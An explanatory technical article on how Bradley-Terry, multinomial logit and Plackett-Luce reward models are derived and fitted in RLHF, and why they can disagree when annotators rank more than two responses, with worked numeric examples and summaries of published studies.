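# Bradley-Terry and multinomial logit reward models: why they can disagree when people rank more than two responses

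## How comparisons between responses are turned into rewards

A reward model assigns a single score to each response to a prompt, and its developers fit it so that responses people prefer score higher. Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that helped turn language models from programs that continue a text into assistants that answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human judgments of responses and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A simpler use of the scores is best-of-N, in which a developer samples N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

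The human judgments are usually comparisons, and most developers fit them with the Bradley-Terry model, which handles two responses at a time. Annotators often see more than two, though. For longer lists, statisticians have long used the multinomial logit to model the choice of a favorite and the Plackett-Luce model to model a ranking of the whole list. All three models rest on the same assumptions about how people choose, so they give the same reward differences when those assumptions are accurate and data are plentiful. When the assumptions are inaccurate, however, two reward models trained on the same annotators' judgments can rank the same responses in opposite orders.

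### What annotators do

When people grade a response out of ten, their grades depend partly on what each person means by a seven. Comparing responses avoids this problem. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recommends comparisons for experiments that have no natural measuring scale. Bradley came to the subject through taste tests, where people also find it easier to judge only a few samples at a time.

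The responses that an annotator sees together for one prompt form a choice set. The annotator may pick the better of two, pick the best of several, or rank them all. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. According to Lambert, the developers then split each ranking into all the pairs it implies, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

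Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of rival language models. One arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 matches on average, enough to estimate one number per model. In reward modeling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to learn which features of a text go with being preferred and use them to score responses that no annotator has read. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer that converts the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a number. The formulas can be derived without the network, by treating each response's reward as a separate number.

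### One story behind three formulas

Suppose each response i in the choice set has a reward r(i). When an annotator reads a response, random noise is added to its reward. The annotator then picks the response with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model, where "utility" means what machine learning researchers call reward.

The noise can represent inconsistency within an annotator, who may judge the same pair differently on different days. It can also represent variation between annotators who are each consistent, in which case the randomness lies in who happens to receive the prompt. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the two interpretations are formally equivalent when each person makes a single choice. Sun and colleagues use the second, treating an annotator's verdict as fixed by the rewards plus that annotator's bias toward each response.

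To calculate probabilities, suppose each response's noise is independent of the others' and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Gumbel noise stays below a value x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If we call w(i) = e^(r(i)) the weight of response i, then its total, r(i) plus noise, stays below x with probability exp(−w(i)·e^(−x)). Because the noise terms are independent, the probabilities for several responses multiply, so their weights add in the exponent. All the totals in the list therefore stay below x with probability exp(−W·e^(−x)), where W is the sum of the weights.

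The chance that response i comes out on top follows in one line. Take the density of i's total at x, multiply it by the probability that every other total is below x, and integrate over x:

∫ w(i)·e^(−x)·exp(−w(i)·e^(−x)) · exp(−(W − w(i))·e^(−x)) dx = (w(i)/W) · ∫ W·e^(−x)·exp(−W·e^(−x)) dx = w(i)/W

The second integral equals 1, because its integrand is the density of the highest total in the list. The result is the **multinomial logit**:

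P(i is the choice from the list) = w(i) / (sum of the weights in the list)

With only two responses in the list, A and B, this becomes the **Bradley-Terry model**:

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in reward, often written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probability, which depends only on the difference.

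For rankings, it helps to see the same story as a race. Turn each total U into an arrival time e^(−U), so that the highest total arrives first. A short calculation shows that response i is still on its way at time t with probability exp(−w(i)·t). That is the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate w(i), such as the first goal in one of the game scenarios that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, use to motivate the formula for pairs. Waiting times of this kind have no memory. Once the first response has arrived, the others are in the same position as if the race had just begun without it. Second place is then another multinomial logit choice among the responses that remain, and so on down the list. This is the **Plackett-Luce model**:

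P(ranking 1, 2, …, K) = w(1)/(w(1) + … + w(K)) × w(2)/(w(2) + … + w(K)) × … × w(K−1)/(w(K−1) + w(K))

An annotator who draws the noise once and ranks the responses by their totals therefore produces each ranking with the same probability as one who picks a favorite, sets it aside, and chooses again from the rest with fresh noise. Economists call this model the rank-ordered or exploded logit.

One justification for using Gumbel noise rather than the more familiar normal noise is that an impression may be the strongest of many small stimuli, an idea Hamilton and colleagues trace to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. The maximum of many random quantities tends toward a Gumbel distribution in the common cases, whereas their average tends toward a normal one. Normal noise gives the older Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Bradley reports that for pairs the two models give very similar results in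 applications. Yellott's 1977 paper *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* proved that other noise distributions reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs exactly, so pairs alone can't fully settle the choice of distribution even in principle. Longer lists narrow the choice. McFadden states that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, the multinomial logit holds only if that distribution is the Gumbel (which McFadden, following an older usage, calls the Weibull).

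### Three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1

If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have weights of 4, 2 and 1, their rewards are the natural logarithms of those weights, about 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

Responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, which sum to 7. If annotators see all three and pick the best, they choose A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7. If they see only two at a time, A beats B with probability 4/6, or odds of 2 to 1. B beats C with probability 2/3, also odds of 2 to 1, and A beats C with probability 4/5, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, here 2 × 2 = 4. This holds whenever each response has a single weight.

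For the ranking A, B, C, the annotator first picks A from all three (4/7) and then B from the remaining two (2/3). The product is 8/21, or about 38%. The other five rankings work the same way:

| Ranking | First choice × second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 = 40/105 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 = 20/105 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 = 24/105 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 = 6/105 |
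| C, A, B | 1/7 × 2/3 | 2/21 = 10/105 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 1/3 | 1/21 = 5/105 |

A ranks above B in the first, second and fifth rows, whose probabilities add up to 70/105, or 2/3. This is also the probability that annotators prefer A when they compare only A and B.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

This stability is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two responses does not depend on what else is in the choice set. In the example, annotators who see only A and B choose them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, a ratio of 2. Adding C lowers the probabilities to 4/7 and 2/7. Each falls by a seventh of its earlier value, so the ratio is still 2.

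The formula has the property because both probabilities have the same denominator, the sum of the weights, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The reverse also holds. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom about choice that involves no noise. Under the axiom, the probability of choosing an item from a smaller set equals its share of the choices in the full set, divided by the combined share of everything in the smaller set. Hamilton and colleagues show that the shares in the full set can then serve as the weights. If A and B have shares of 4/7 and 2/7, the axiom gives A a probability of (4/7)/(6/7) = 2/3 against B. Multiplying all the shares by the same positive number gives weights that work equally well. For choices from lists, IIA and the multinomial logit are therefore equivalent, provided every response has some chance of being chosen.

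IIA is a strong assumption about how people choose, and it is often false. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, call it intuitively pleasing but cite behavioral experiments in which people violate it. A well-known violation is the compromise effect, in which people tend to choose the middle option, such as the middle-priced wine. Adding a more expensive bottle can then change the odds between the two already on the list. In a random utility model, the likely reason IIA fails is that the noise terms are not independent. For example, an annotator's preference for short answers raises the utility of every short answer in the list. This correlates their noise terms, and correlated noise need not produce a multinomial logit.

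### Where the formulas came from

The pairwise formula is the oldest. Ernst Zermelo proposed it for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Luce's axiom of 1959 extended the idea from pairs to choice sets of any size, and economists took it up in the 1960s. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974, became the standard reference for the multinomial logit. Rankings came last, in Plackett's *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), which defined probabilities over all the orderings of a set of objects and applied them to voting data.

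Language model developers adopted these models largely unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular way to train a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It gives one version of the method for Bradley-Terry and another for Plackett-Luce.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

So far, the rewards were known and the choices followed from them. A developer instead has recorded choices and must estimate the rewards from them. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

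Suppose three annotators compare A and B, and two of them prefer A. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of these three choices is σ(d) × σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)). This is 0.125 when d = 0 and about 0.09 when d = 2. It is highest, about 0.148, when d is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Fitting the model means choosing this d, which makes the predicted probability of preferring A, σ(d), equal to the observed share, 2/3.

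With many comparisons the probabilities multiply into something tiny, so developers add up logarithms instead and flip the sign to get a loss that they can minimize. For one comparison the Bradley-Terry loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected response scores higher. Training adjusts the network's parameters after each batch to lower the average loss. According to Lambert, developers most commonly make a single pass through the data, because reward models overfit easily.

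Such a fit can also predict preferences between pairs that nobody compared. Bradley gives the example of a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons in total and none between variants 3 and 4. Maximum likelihood gave the four variants weights of about 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These weights imply that variant 3 would beat variant 4 with probability 0.62, based only on how each did against variants 1 and 2. The model also fitted the observed comparisons. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 trials, and the fitted weights implied about 116. Bradley's formal test gave no reason to doubt the model on these data.

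For longer lists, the loss has the same form but a different probability inside the logarithm. A top-choice fit uses only which response the annotator picked as best, and takes the multinomial logit probability of that pick. A full-ranking fit uses the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. The developers of Starling, an early open model, trained their reward model with a loss of this type. An all-pairs fit, as used for InstructGPT, splits the ranking into pairs and adds up their Bradley-Terry losses. McFadden notes that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the multinomial logit likelihood has a single peak, which a computer can find efficiently. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and Sun and colleagues allow in their analysis for a gap between the trained network and the best one available. Two training runs can therefore differ slightly for reasons unrelated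 to the choice of formula.

When the choice set has two responses, the multinomial logit is the Bradley-Terry model. So is Plackett-Luce, because only one response is left after the first choice. On data made up of separate pairs, all three fits therefore minimize the same loss and return the same rewards. The formulas can cause disagreement only when choice sets have three or more responses. The disagreement can then come from the data format, since a favorite, a full ranking and a set of pairs cut from that ranking give the fit different information. It can also come from a failed assumption, most likely IIA.

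## When the fits agree, and how splitting a ranking into pairs can break the agreement

If annotators rank responses exactly as the Plackett-Luce model describes, an all-pairs fit and a full-ranking fit converge to the same reward differences as the data grow. They agree because any two responses in the ranking, considered on their own, follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards. This is true even though the Plackett-Luce probability of a ranking of nine responses is not the product of its 36 Bradley-Terry probabilities. The agreement also depends on which pairs the developers keep, because some ways of choosing pairs change the odds that one response beats another. One of these methods can give the better of two responses the lower score even when every annotator follows the model perfectly.

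### Why every pair in the ranking follows Bradley-Terry

Take two responses, A and B, somewhere in a longer list. The annotator builds the ranking from the top, picking one response at a time. The order of A and B stays open until the annotator picks one of them, and that pick settles it. Suppose the weights of the responses still in the list at that moment sum to R. The annotator picks A with probability w(A)/R and B with probability w(B)/R. Given that the pick is one of these two, the probability that it is A is

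(w(A)/R) / (w(A)/R + w(B)/R) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

R cancels, so the probability is the same whichever responses the annotator has already placed and however many remain. It is therefore also the overall probability.

With unlimited data, both fits therefore recover the true reward differences. As in the earlier example with three annotators, the Bradley-Terry loss for A and B is smallest when the fitted probability equals the share of rankings that put A above B. By the argument above, that share is σ(r(A) − r(B)), so the true rewards minimize the loss for every pair at once. They therefore minimize the total loss too, and any other set of reward differences has a higher loss on at least one pair.

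With unlimited data, fitting full rankings by maximum likelihood reproduces the true probability of every ranking. Adding up the probabilities of the rankings that put A above B gives the odds for that pair, which determine the difference between their rewards. Two sets of rewards with the same ranking probabilities must therefore have the same differences. Both arguments assume that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true rewards and that chains of comparisons link all the responses.

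Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved bounds on the error of both fits when data is limited. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of d known features, such as a language model's internal representation, so the fit only has to find the d weights. Both bounds are proportional to the square root of d/n, where n is the number of rankings, so halving them takes four times as many rankings.

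Their measure of error gives little weight to reward differences that the comparisons barely cover, so a fit can have low error on this measure and still give a rarely compared response an inaccurate reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the developers collect. This problem can occur with either way of fitting a ranking.

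### What 36 pairs from one ranking are worth

Each pair from a ranking follows Bradley-Terry, but the pairs are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Three separate comparisons could turn out in eight ways, but a ranking of three responses allows only six of them. Even when one result does not force another, it can make the other more likely, because the noise that lifted A above B also helps A against C. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, A beats both B and C in 4/7 of rankings, or about 57%. If the two comparisons were independent, A would win both with probability 2/3 × 4/5, or about 53%.

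Dependence arises when two pairs share a response. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use a result from Hunter (2004) that pairs with no response in common are independent under Plackett-Luce. This is plausible in the race described earlier, because which of A and B arrives first depends only on their own arrival times, which are independent of those of C and D. Wang and colleagues suspect that this independence is an artifact of the model. If a list contained several copies of A and several copies of B, the model would treat them as several independent comparisons of A with B, but a real annotator would be unlikely to judge each pair of copies afresh.

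An all-pairs fit ignores the dependence between pairs. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) treats it as a quasi-likelihood method, which maximizes a formula other than the true probability of the data. The estimates still converge, but error bars calculated as if the pairs were independent are too narrow.

Suppose, for example, that all K responses have the same reward, so every ranking is equally likely. The all-pairs fit then depends only on how many of the others each response beats in each ranking. That number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, so its variance is (K² − 1)/12. If the response's K − 1 comparisons were independent coin flips, the variance would be only (K − 1)/4. The ratio of the two variances is (K + 1)/3. For lists of nine, the true variance of the estimates is therefore 3.3 times what a calculation that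 assumes independence gives, and correct error bars are about 1.8 times as wide.

Zhu and colleagues give a variance formula that correctly accounts for the correlations between pairs from the same ranking, whatever the rewards are. It adds up the contributions of all the pairs in a ranking before squaring them. A developer who estimates error bars by resampling can also account for these correlations by resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs.

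The dependence also makes the all-pairs fit waste some information. Zhu and colleagues show that the full-ranking fit has the smaller variance once there are many rankings, a general property of maximum likelihood when the model is true. When the rewards are equal, the variance of a fitted reward difference, multiplied by the number of rankings, is 8(K + 1)/(3K) for the all-pairs fit and 2(K − 1)/(K − H) for the full-ranking fit, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The table converts these variances into the number of independent comparisons, spread evenly over the same pairs, that would be equally informative.

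| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Independent comparisons' worth, all-pairs fit | Independent comparisons' worth, full-ranking fit | Extra rankings the all-pairs fit needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 9% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 14% |

The last column approaches a third as lists grow longer. The figures change when rewards are unequal, but simulations by Zhu and colleagues show the same pattern. They randomly drew three features per response and the true feature weights, generated 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted them both ways. Both fits converged, but the full-ranking fit had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for lists of nine.

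One result in their paper seems to point the other way. With limited data, their upper limit on the error of the full-ranking fit grows with the length of the list, by a factor of K², while their limit for the all-pairs fit has no such factor. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to a loose proof, and it does not appear in the errors from their simulations.

### How InstructGPT handled its pairs

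*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the most influential use of pair splitting. OpenAI asked people to rank four to nine responses at once because this produced comparisons faster than showing two at a time. Zhu and colleagues cite advice from decision researchers to stop at seven. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. With one ranking per prompt, that makes about 200,000 pairs if every ranking had four responses, and 1.2 million if every ranking had nine.

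At first the developers shuffled all the pairs together, as if each came from a separate task. The reward model then overfitted within a single pass through the data. A response from a list of K appears in K − 1 pairs, so shuffling spread up to eight updates on the same text across the training run, much as if the developers had made several passes. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same batch and averaging their losses:

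loss for one prompt = −(average over its K(K − 1)/2 pairs) of log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Validation accuracy improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because the network processed each response once per prompt instead of once for every pair it appeared in. The full-ranking loss needs the same K scores, so saving compute is not a reason to prefer pairs.

Lambert points out that averaging also stops prompts with long lists from dominating the loss. It gives a list of nine the same weight as a list of four, instead of six times as much. In the equal-reward case above, a list of nine carries three times the information of a list of four, so the most efficient weighting is between these two. Under Plackett-Luce, the weighting affects only how quickly the fit converges, because the same rewards fit every pair best.

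Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the two losses on rankings of images of a simulated robot arm. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked the images by how far the arm had progressed with a task. The researchers fitted reward models to rankings of three, four or five images, either whole or split into all pairs, and trained the robot on the resulting rewards. Across three tasks and three list lengths, the success rates differed noticeably only once. On a button-pressing task with lists of five, the robot succeeded 26% of the time with the full-ranking loss and 7% with pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

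Katkuri and colleagues ran each setup only five times, and success rates varied widely between runs. For lists this short, the theory predicts that splitting into pairs requires 4 to 9% more rankings to match the full-ranking fit, at least when rewards are equal. Their experiment could not have detected an effect that small. They also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting into pairs performed better than the full-ranking fit on the same rankings. Developers who already split rankings into all pairs therefore have only a modest efficiency reason to switch to the full-ranking fit.

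### Which pairs preserve the odds

Statisticians call splitting rankings into pairs "rank-breaking", and a developer does not have to keep every pair. An annotator who picks only a winner produces fewer pairs than one who ranks every response. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives an example in which choosing a from a, b and c yields the pairs a over b and a over c, but no pair comparing b with c.

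The next table uses 105 hypothetical rankings of the responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, in exactly the proportions worked out earlier, from 40 in the order A, B, C down to 5 in the order C, B, A. Each row keeps different pairs from these rankings and counts the wins, which shows how much the choice of pairs matters.

| Pairs kept | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70 to 35 = 2 | 84 to 21 = 4 | 70 to 35 = 2 |
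| Best against each of the rest | 60 to 30 = 2 | 60 to 15 = 4 | 30 to 15 = 2 |
| Adjacent places only | 50 to 29 ≈ 1.72 | 44 to 16 = 2.75 | 46 to 25 = 1.84 |
| Best against worst only | 20 to 6 ≈ 3.33 | 40 to 5 = 8 | 24 to 10 = 2.4 |

Pairing the best response with each of the rest preserves the odds, because the annotator picks each response first with probability proportional to its weight. A pair of A and B enters the data only when one of them comes first, and the odds that it is A rather than B are w(A) to w(B). The same holds for second place among the remaining responses, and so on down the list. Keeping all pairs combines the pairs from every stage, so it preserves the odds too.

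Using only adjacent pairs biases the estimate because the data include a win only if the loser comes immediately after the winner. When A comes first, B is second in 2/3 of cases. When B comes first, A is second in 4/5 of cases, because A is the stronger response. B's wins over A are therefore more likely to enter the data than A's wins over B, which pulls the estimated odds toward even. Keeping only the best and the worst has the opposite effect. B finishes last in 1/3 of the cases where A comes first, but A finishes last in only 1/5 of the cases where B comes first. A's wins are then more likely to be included, which exaggerates the difference between the two responses.

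The distortion from adjacent pairs is also easier for a developer to notice than the one from best-against-worst pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds for A against B times the odds for B against C must equal the odds for A against C. For adjacent pairs, 1.72 × 1.84 is about 3.17, but the data give 2.75, so no set of weights can match all three figures. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives odds of about 1.66 for A against B, 1.76 for B against C and 2.92 for A against C, and a large enough sample would reveal the poor match. For best-against-worst pairs, the odds of 3.33 and 2.4 multiply to exactly 8, the odds for A against C. In a list of three, these pairs always fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so a test of fit on that list would not detect that the weights are wrong, with each w replaced by w/(W − w), where W is the sum of the weights in the list.

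The new weights depend on W, and hence on the other responses in the choice set, so the distortion can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose annotators see two lists for the same prompt. The first contains X, M and T, with weights 4, 1 and 16, and the second contains Y, M and U, with weights 3, 1 and 1. X is better than Y, and the two can be compared through M, which is in both lists.

- In the first list, X comes first and M last with probability 4/21 × 16/17, and M comes first and X last with probability 1/21 × 16/20. The odds of X over M are about 4.7.
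- In the second list, Y comes first and M last with probability 3/5 × 1/2, and M comes first and Y last with probability 1/5 × 1/4. The odds of Y over M are 6.

A Bradley-Terry fit to the best-against-worst pairs matches both lists exactly and gives Y a higher reward than X. An all-pairs fit to the same rankings recovers odds of 4 and 3 and puts X first. The annotators satisfied IIA throughout, but the developer's choice of pairs made the odds depend on the rest of the list.

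Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that if rankings follow Plackett-Luce, a fit to pairs recovers the true rewards only if the developer compares the response in each place with every response below it and gives all the comparisons from one place the same weight. The weight can differ from place to place, and can be zero. Khetan and Oh had already shown that selections of this form do recover the true rewards. A developer can therefore keep only the first-place comparisons, or count them double, but can't keep only adjacent pairs or only the best and worst.

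They found a stricter rule for random utility models with symmetric noise, such as normal noise. The developer must keep all pairs with equal weight and replace the Bradley-Terry probability with the one implied by the noise. Azari Soufiani and colleagues had used all pairs in this way in 2014, after doing the same for Plackett-Luce in 2013. Keeping all pairs is therefore the only selection that is safe under both kinds of noise. If a person adds one draw of noise to each response's utility and ranks the responses by their totals, A ranks above B exactly when A's total is higher, whatever the shape of the noise. Comparing only the winner with the rest discards the cases in which a third response beat both A and B, and only Gumbel noise guarantees that the odds of A beating B are the same in the remaining cases.

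### Pairing the best of N responses with a rejected one

Developers of reward models often don't collect a full ranking. They sample N responses to a prompt, ask a judge for the best one, and pair it with a rejected response from the same sample. In best-versus-random data, the rejected response is chosen at random from the others. In best-versus-worst data, it is the one the judge likes least.

If the judge follows Plackett-Luce, pairing the best response with a random other response doesn't distort the odds. Each comparison between the first-place response and another response is equally likely to be kept, so the odds of A beating B stay at w(A) to w(B). Pairing the best response with the worst causes the distortion described above.

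Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied a different kind of judge, one who makes no mistakes. Each response has a hidden true reward, there are no ties, and the judge always identifies the best of the N. They began with a simplified version in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw, unconnected to the sample that produced the winner. In that version the pairs follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and the learned reward of a response y is

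r(y) = log( P_best(y) / P_base(y) ) + a constant

P_base(y) is the probability that the language model produces y in one draw, and P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of N draws. P_best(y) equals F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability that a single draw is no better than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it is worse.

Suppose the language model produces a poor, a middling and a good response with probability 1/3 each, and N is 2. The best of two draws is the poor response with probability 1/9, the middling one with probability 3/9 and the good one with probability 5/9, so the learned weights are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. With N = 4, the ratio is 1 to 15 to 65. The order is correct in both cases, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that it always is.

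However, the learned difference between the good response and the middling one depends on N and on how the responses rank within the pool of samples, not on the sizes of their true rewards. It would be the same whether the good response were slightly or vastly better, so it doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one to the other.

A perfect judge can produce pairs with finite odds because of the separate draw. Sometimes the middling response wins its sample and the separate draw produces the good one, so the data show a win for the worse response. These reversed pairs act as noise.

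In real best-versus-random and best-versus-worst data, both responses come from the same sample, so with a perfect judge the preferred response is always the better one. If A beats B every time they are compared, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows. No finite difference minimizes the loss, so such pairs generally have no exact Bradley-Terry form. The learned rewards then depend on whatever stops them from growing, such as a limit built into the reward model. Pukdee and colleagues show that with such a limit, the fit approaches the simplified version's fit as N grows. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for best-versus-random pairs and exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs.

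Human annotators are far from perfect judges in this sense. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So for human data, the noiseless analysis is best treated as one extreme, with Plackett-Luce as a noisier alternative. The noiseless analysis applies more directly when an existing reward model or another automated judge ranks the responses consistently.

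### Wider margins against fewer useful comparisons

A larger N has two opposing effects on the simplified fit. First, it widens the margin, the learned difference in reward between two responses. The margin grows roughly in proportion to N, with slope log(F(y)/F(y′)) for responses y and y′. A wide margin helps when data are scarce, because it takes a larger estimation error to put two responses in the wrong order.

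The second effect of a larger N is that the comparisons connect the responses less well. As N grows, almost every winner is one of the best responses, so the data contain few comparisons among the others. In the example with three responses, the share of pairs that compare the middling response with the poor one falls from 22% at N = 2 to 2% at N = 8. In the limit, best-versus-random data consist only of comparisons with the top response, and best-versus-worst data contain a single pair, the top response against the bottom one. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a connectivity score, which compares how far two reward models differ on the training pairs with how far they differ on the pairs that matter at test time. The score can fall exponentially with N, and when it is low, two models can fit the training data about equally well and still disagree on the test pairs.

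They therefore recommend a large N when labeled pairs are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a simulation with artificial rewards, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8.

The results with real text were less clear-cut. Pukdee and colleagues generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and had an existing reward model judge them. Large samples again helped when pairs were few, but with many pairs, small samples only matched them. In one comparison, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger samples needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many responses, 32,768 against 16,384. Human judges would have to read all of those responses, so counting only labels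 understates the work a large N requires.

A developer can also change the learned reward differences by changing the pool of sampled responses. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when the language model often produces responses of intermediate quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 by making responses in a chosen range of scores more or less common. On a safety dataset, where the reward model must separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, adding lower-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, because the useful comparisons were between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones.

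## What each fit converges to when annotators differ

Annotators can disagree because of random noise, but also because their preferences consistently differ, as when some always prefer a short answer and others always prefer a detailed one. Annotators who share the same preferences form an annotator type, and developers usually don't record which type made which judgment. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even if every type follows Bradley-Terry with its own rewards, a mixture of types generally doesn't follow Bradley-Terry with any single set of rewards.

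When a reward model is fitted to data from annotators who differ, its estimated reward differences usually still converge as the data grow. But the all-pairs, full-ranking and top-choice fits converge to different values, and sometimes they put the same responses in opposite orders.

### Why a wrong model still converges

Suppose a judgment has several possible outcomes, outcome k occurs with true probability q(k), and the model predicts p(k). With plenty of data, the average log probability, which maximum likelihood maximizes, approaches

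Σ q(k) log p(k) = Σ q(k) log q(k) − Σ q(k) log( q(k)/p(k) )

Only the last sum depends on the rewards, so the fit converges to the rewards that minimize it. This sum, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive this convergence for when a single set of parameters minimizes the divergence.

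Each of the three fits applies this rule to different outcomes. For a list of three responses, the top-choice fit compares the predicted and actual probabilities that each response is ranked first. The full-ranking fit compares the probabilities of the six possible rankings. The all-pairs fit compares the probabilities of the two possible orders within each of the three pairs, then adds up the divergences. If annotators follow Plackett-Luce, the same rewards bring all three divergences to zero. Otherwise, reducing the error on one outcome may increase it on another, and the best compromise depends on which outcomes the fit counts.

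### Wins, shares and stages

Calculus shows what each fit preserves. In the all-pairs fit, take one comparison between A and B. The derivative of its loss with respect to A's reward is the predicted probability that A wins, minus 1 if A actually won or 0 if it lost. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero for every response, so

sum of y's predicted win probabilities = number of comparisons y won

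The fit matches each response's total wins, but it can be badly wrong about a particular pair as long as its errors for each response cancel out.

If annotators compare every pair equally often, total wins also determine the order. If we count each response as having one extra comparison with itself, worth half a win, then the predicted win rate of a response with reward t is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z in the list. This average is the same increasing function of t for every response, so a higher win rate always goes with a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching condition back to Zermelo. Early authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, but the argument about order doesn't need that assumption.

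Ordering by average win rate is equivalent to the **Borda count**, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models fitted with Bradley-Terry follow this rule when the data omit something that affects the judgments, such as the annotator's identity.

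The top-choice fit matches how many times annotators chose each response. If they all saw the same list, the fitted probabilities equal the observed shares exactly, whether or not the multinomial logit model is true. If they saw several overlapping lists, the fit has to match only each response's total across the lists.

The full-ranking fit treats each ranking as a series of choices, and at each stage the model predicts which of the remaining responses the annotator will pick next. The fit makes the sum of each response's predicted probabilities, over all the stages where it was still available, equal the number of times annotators picked it. A response drops out once an annotator has placed it, so the number of stages it takes part in depends on the rankings themselves. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* derives this condition and the other two,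 and describes the all-pairs condition as matching each response's average rank.

These results treat each response's reward as a separate number, but a network can't adjust one reward without affecting others. In the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, the all-pairs fit matches feature totals instead of wins. If length is a feature, for example, the total length of the preferred responses must equal the total that the model predicts. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) reports that a linear reward can't always reproduce the Borda count, and that such a fit can even give a response that every annotator prefers a lower reward than the alternative. The Borda result is therefore a guide to what a flexible reward model does with plenty of data, but a small or poorly trained one can depart from it.

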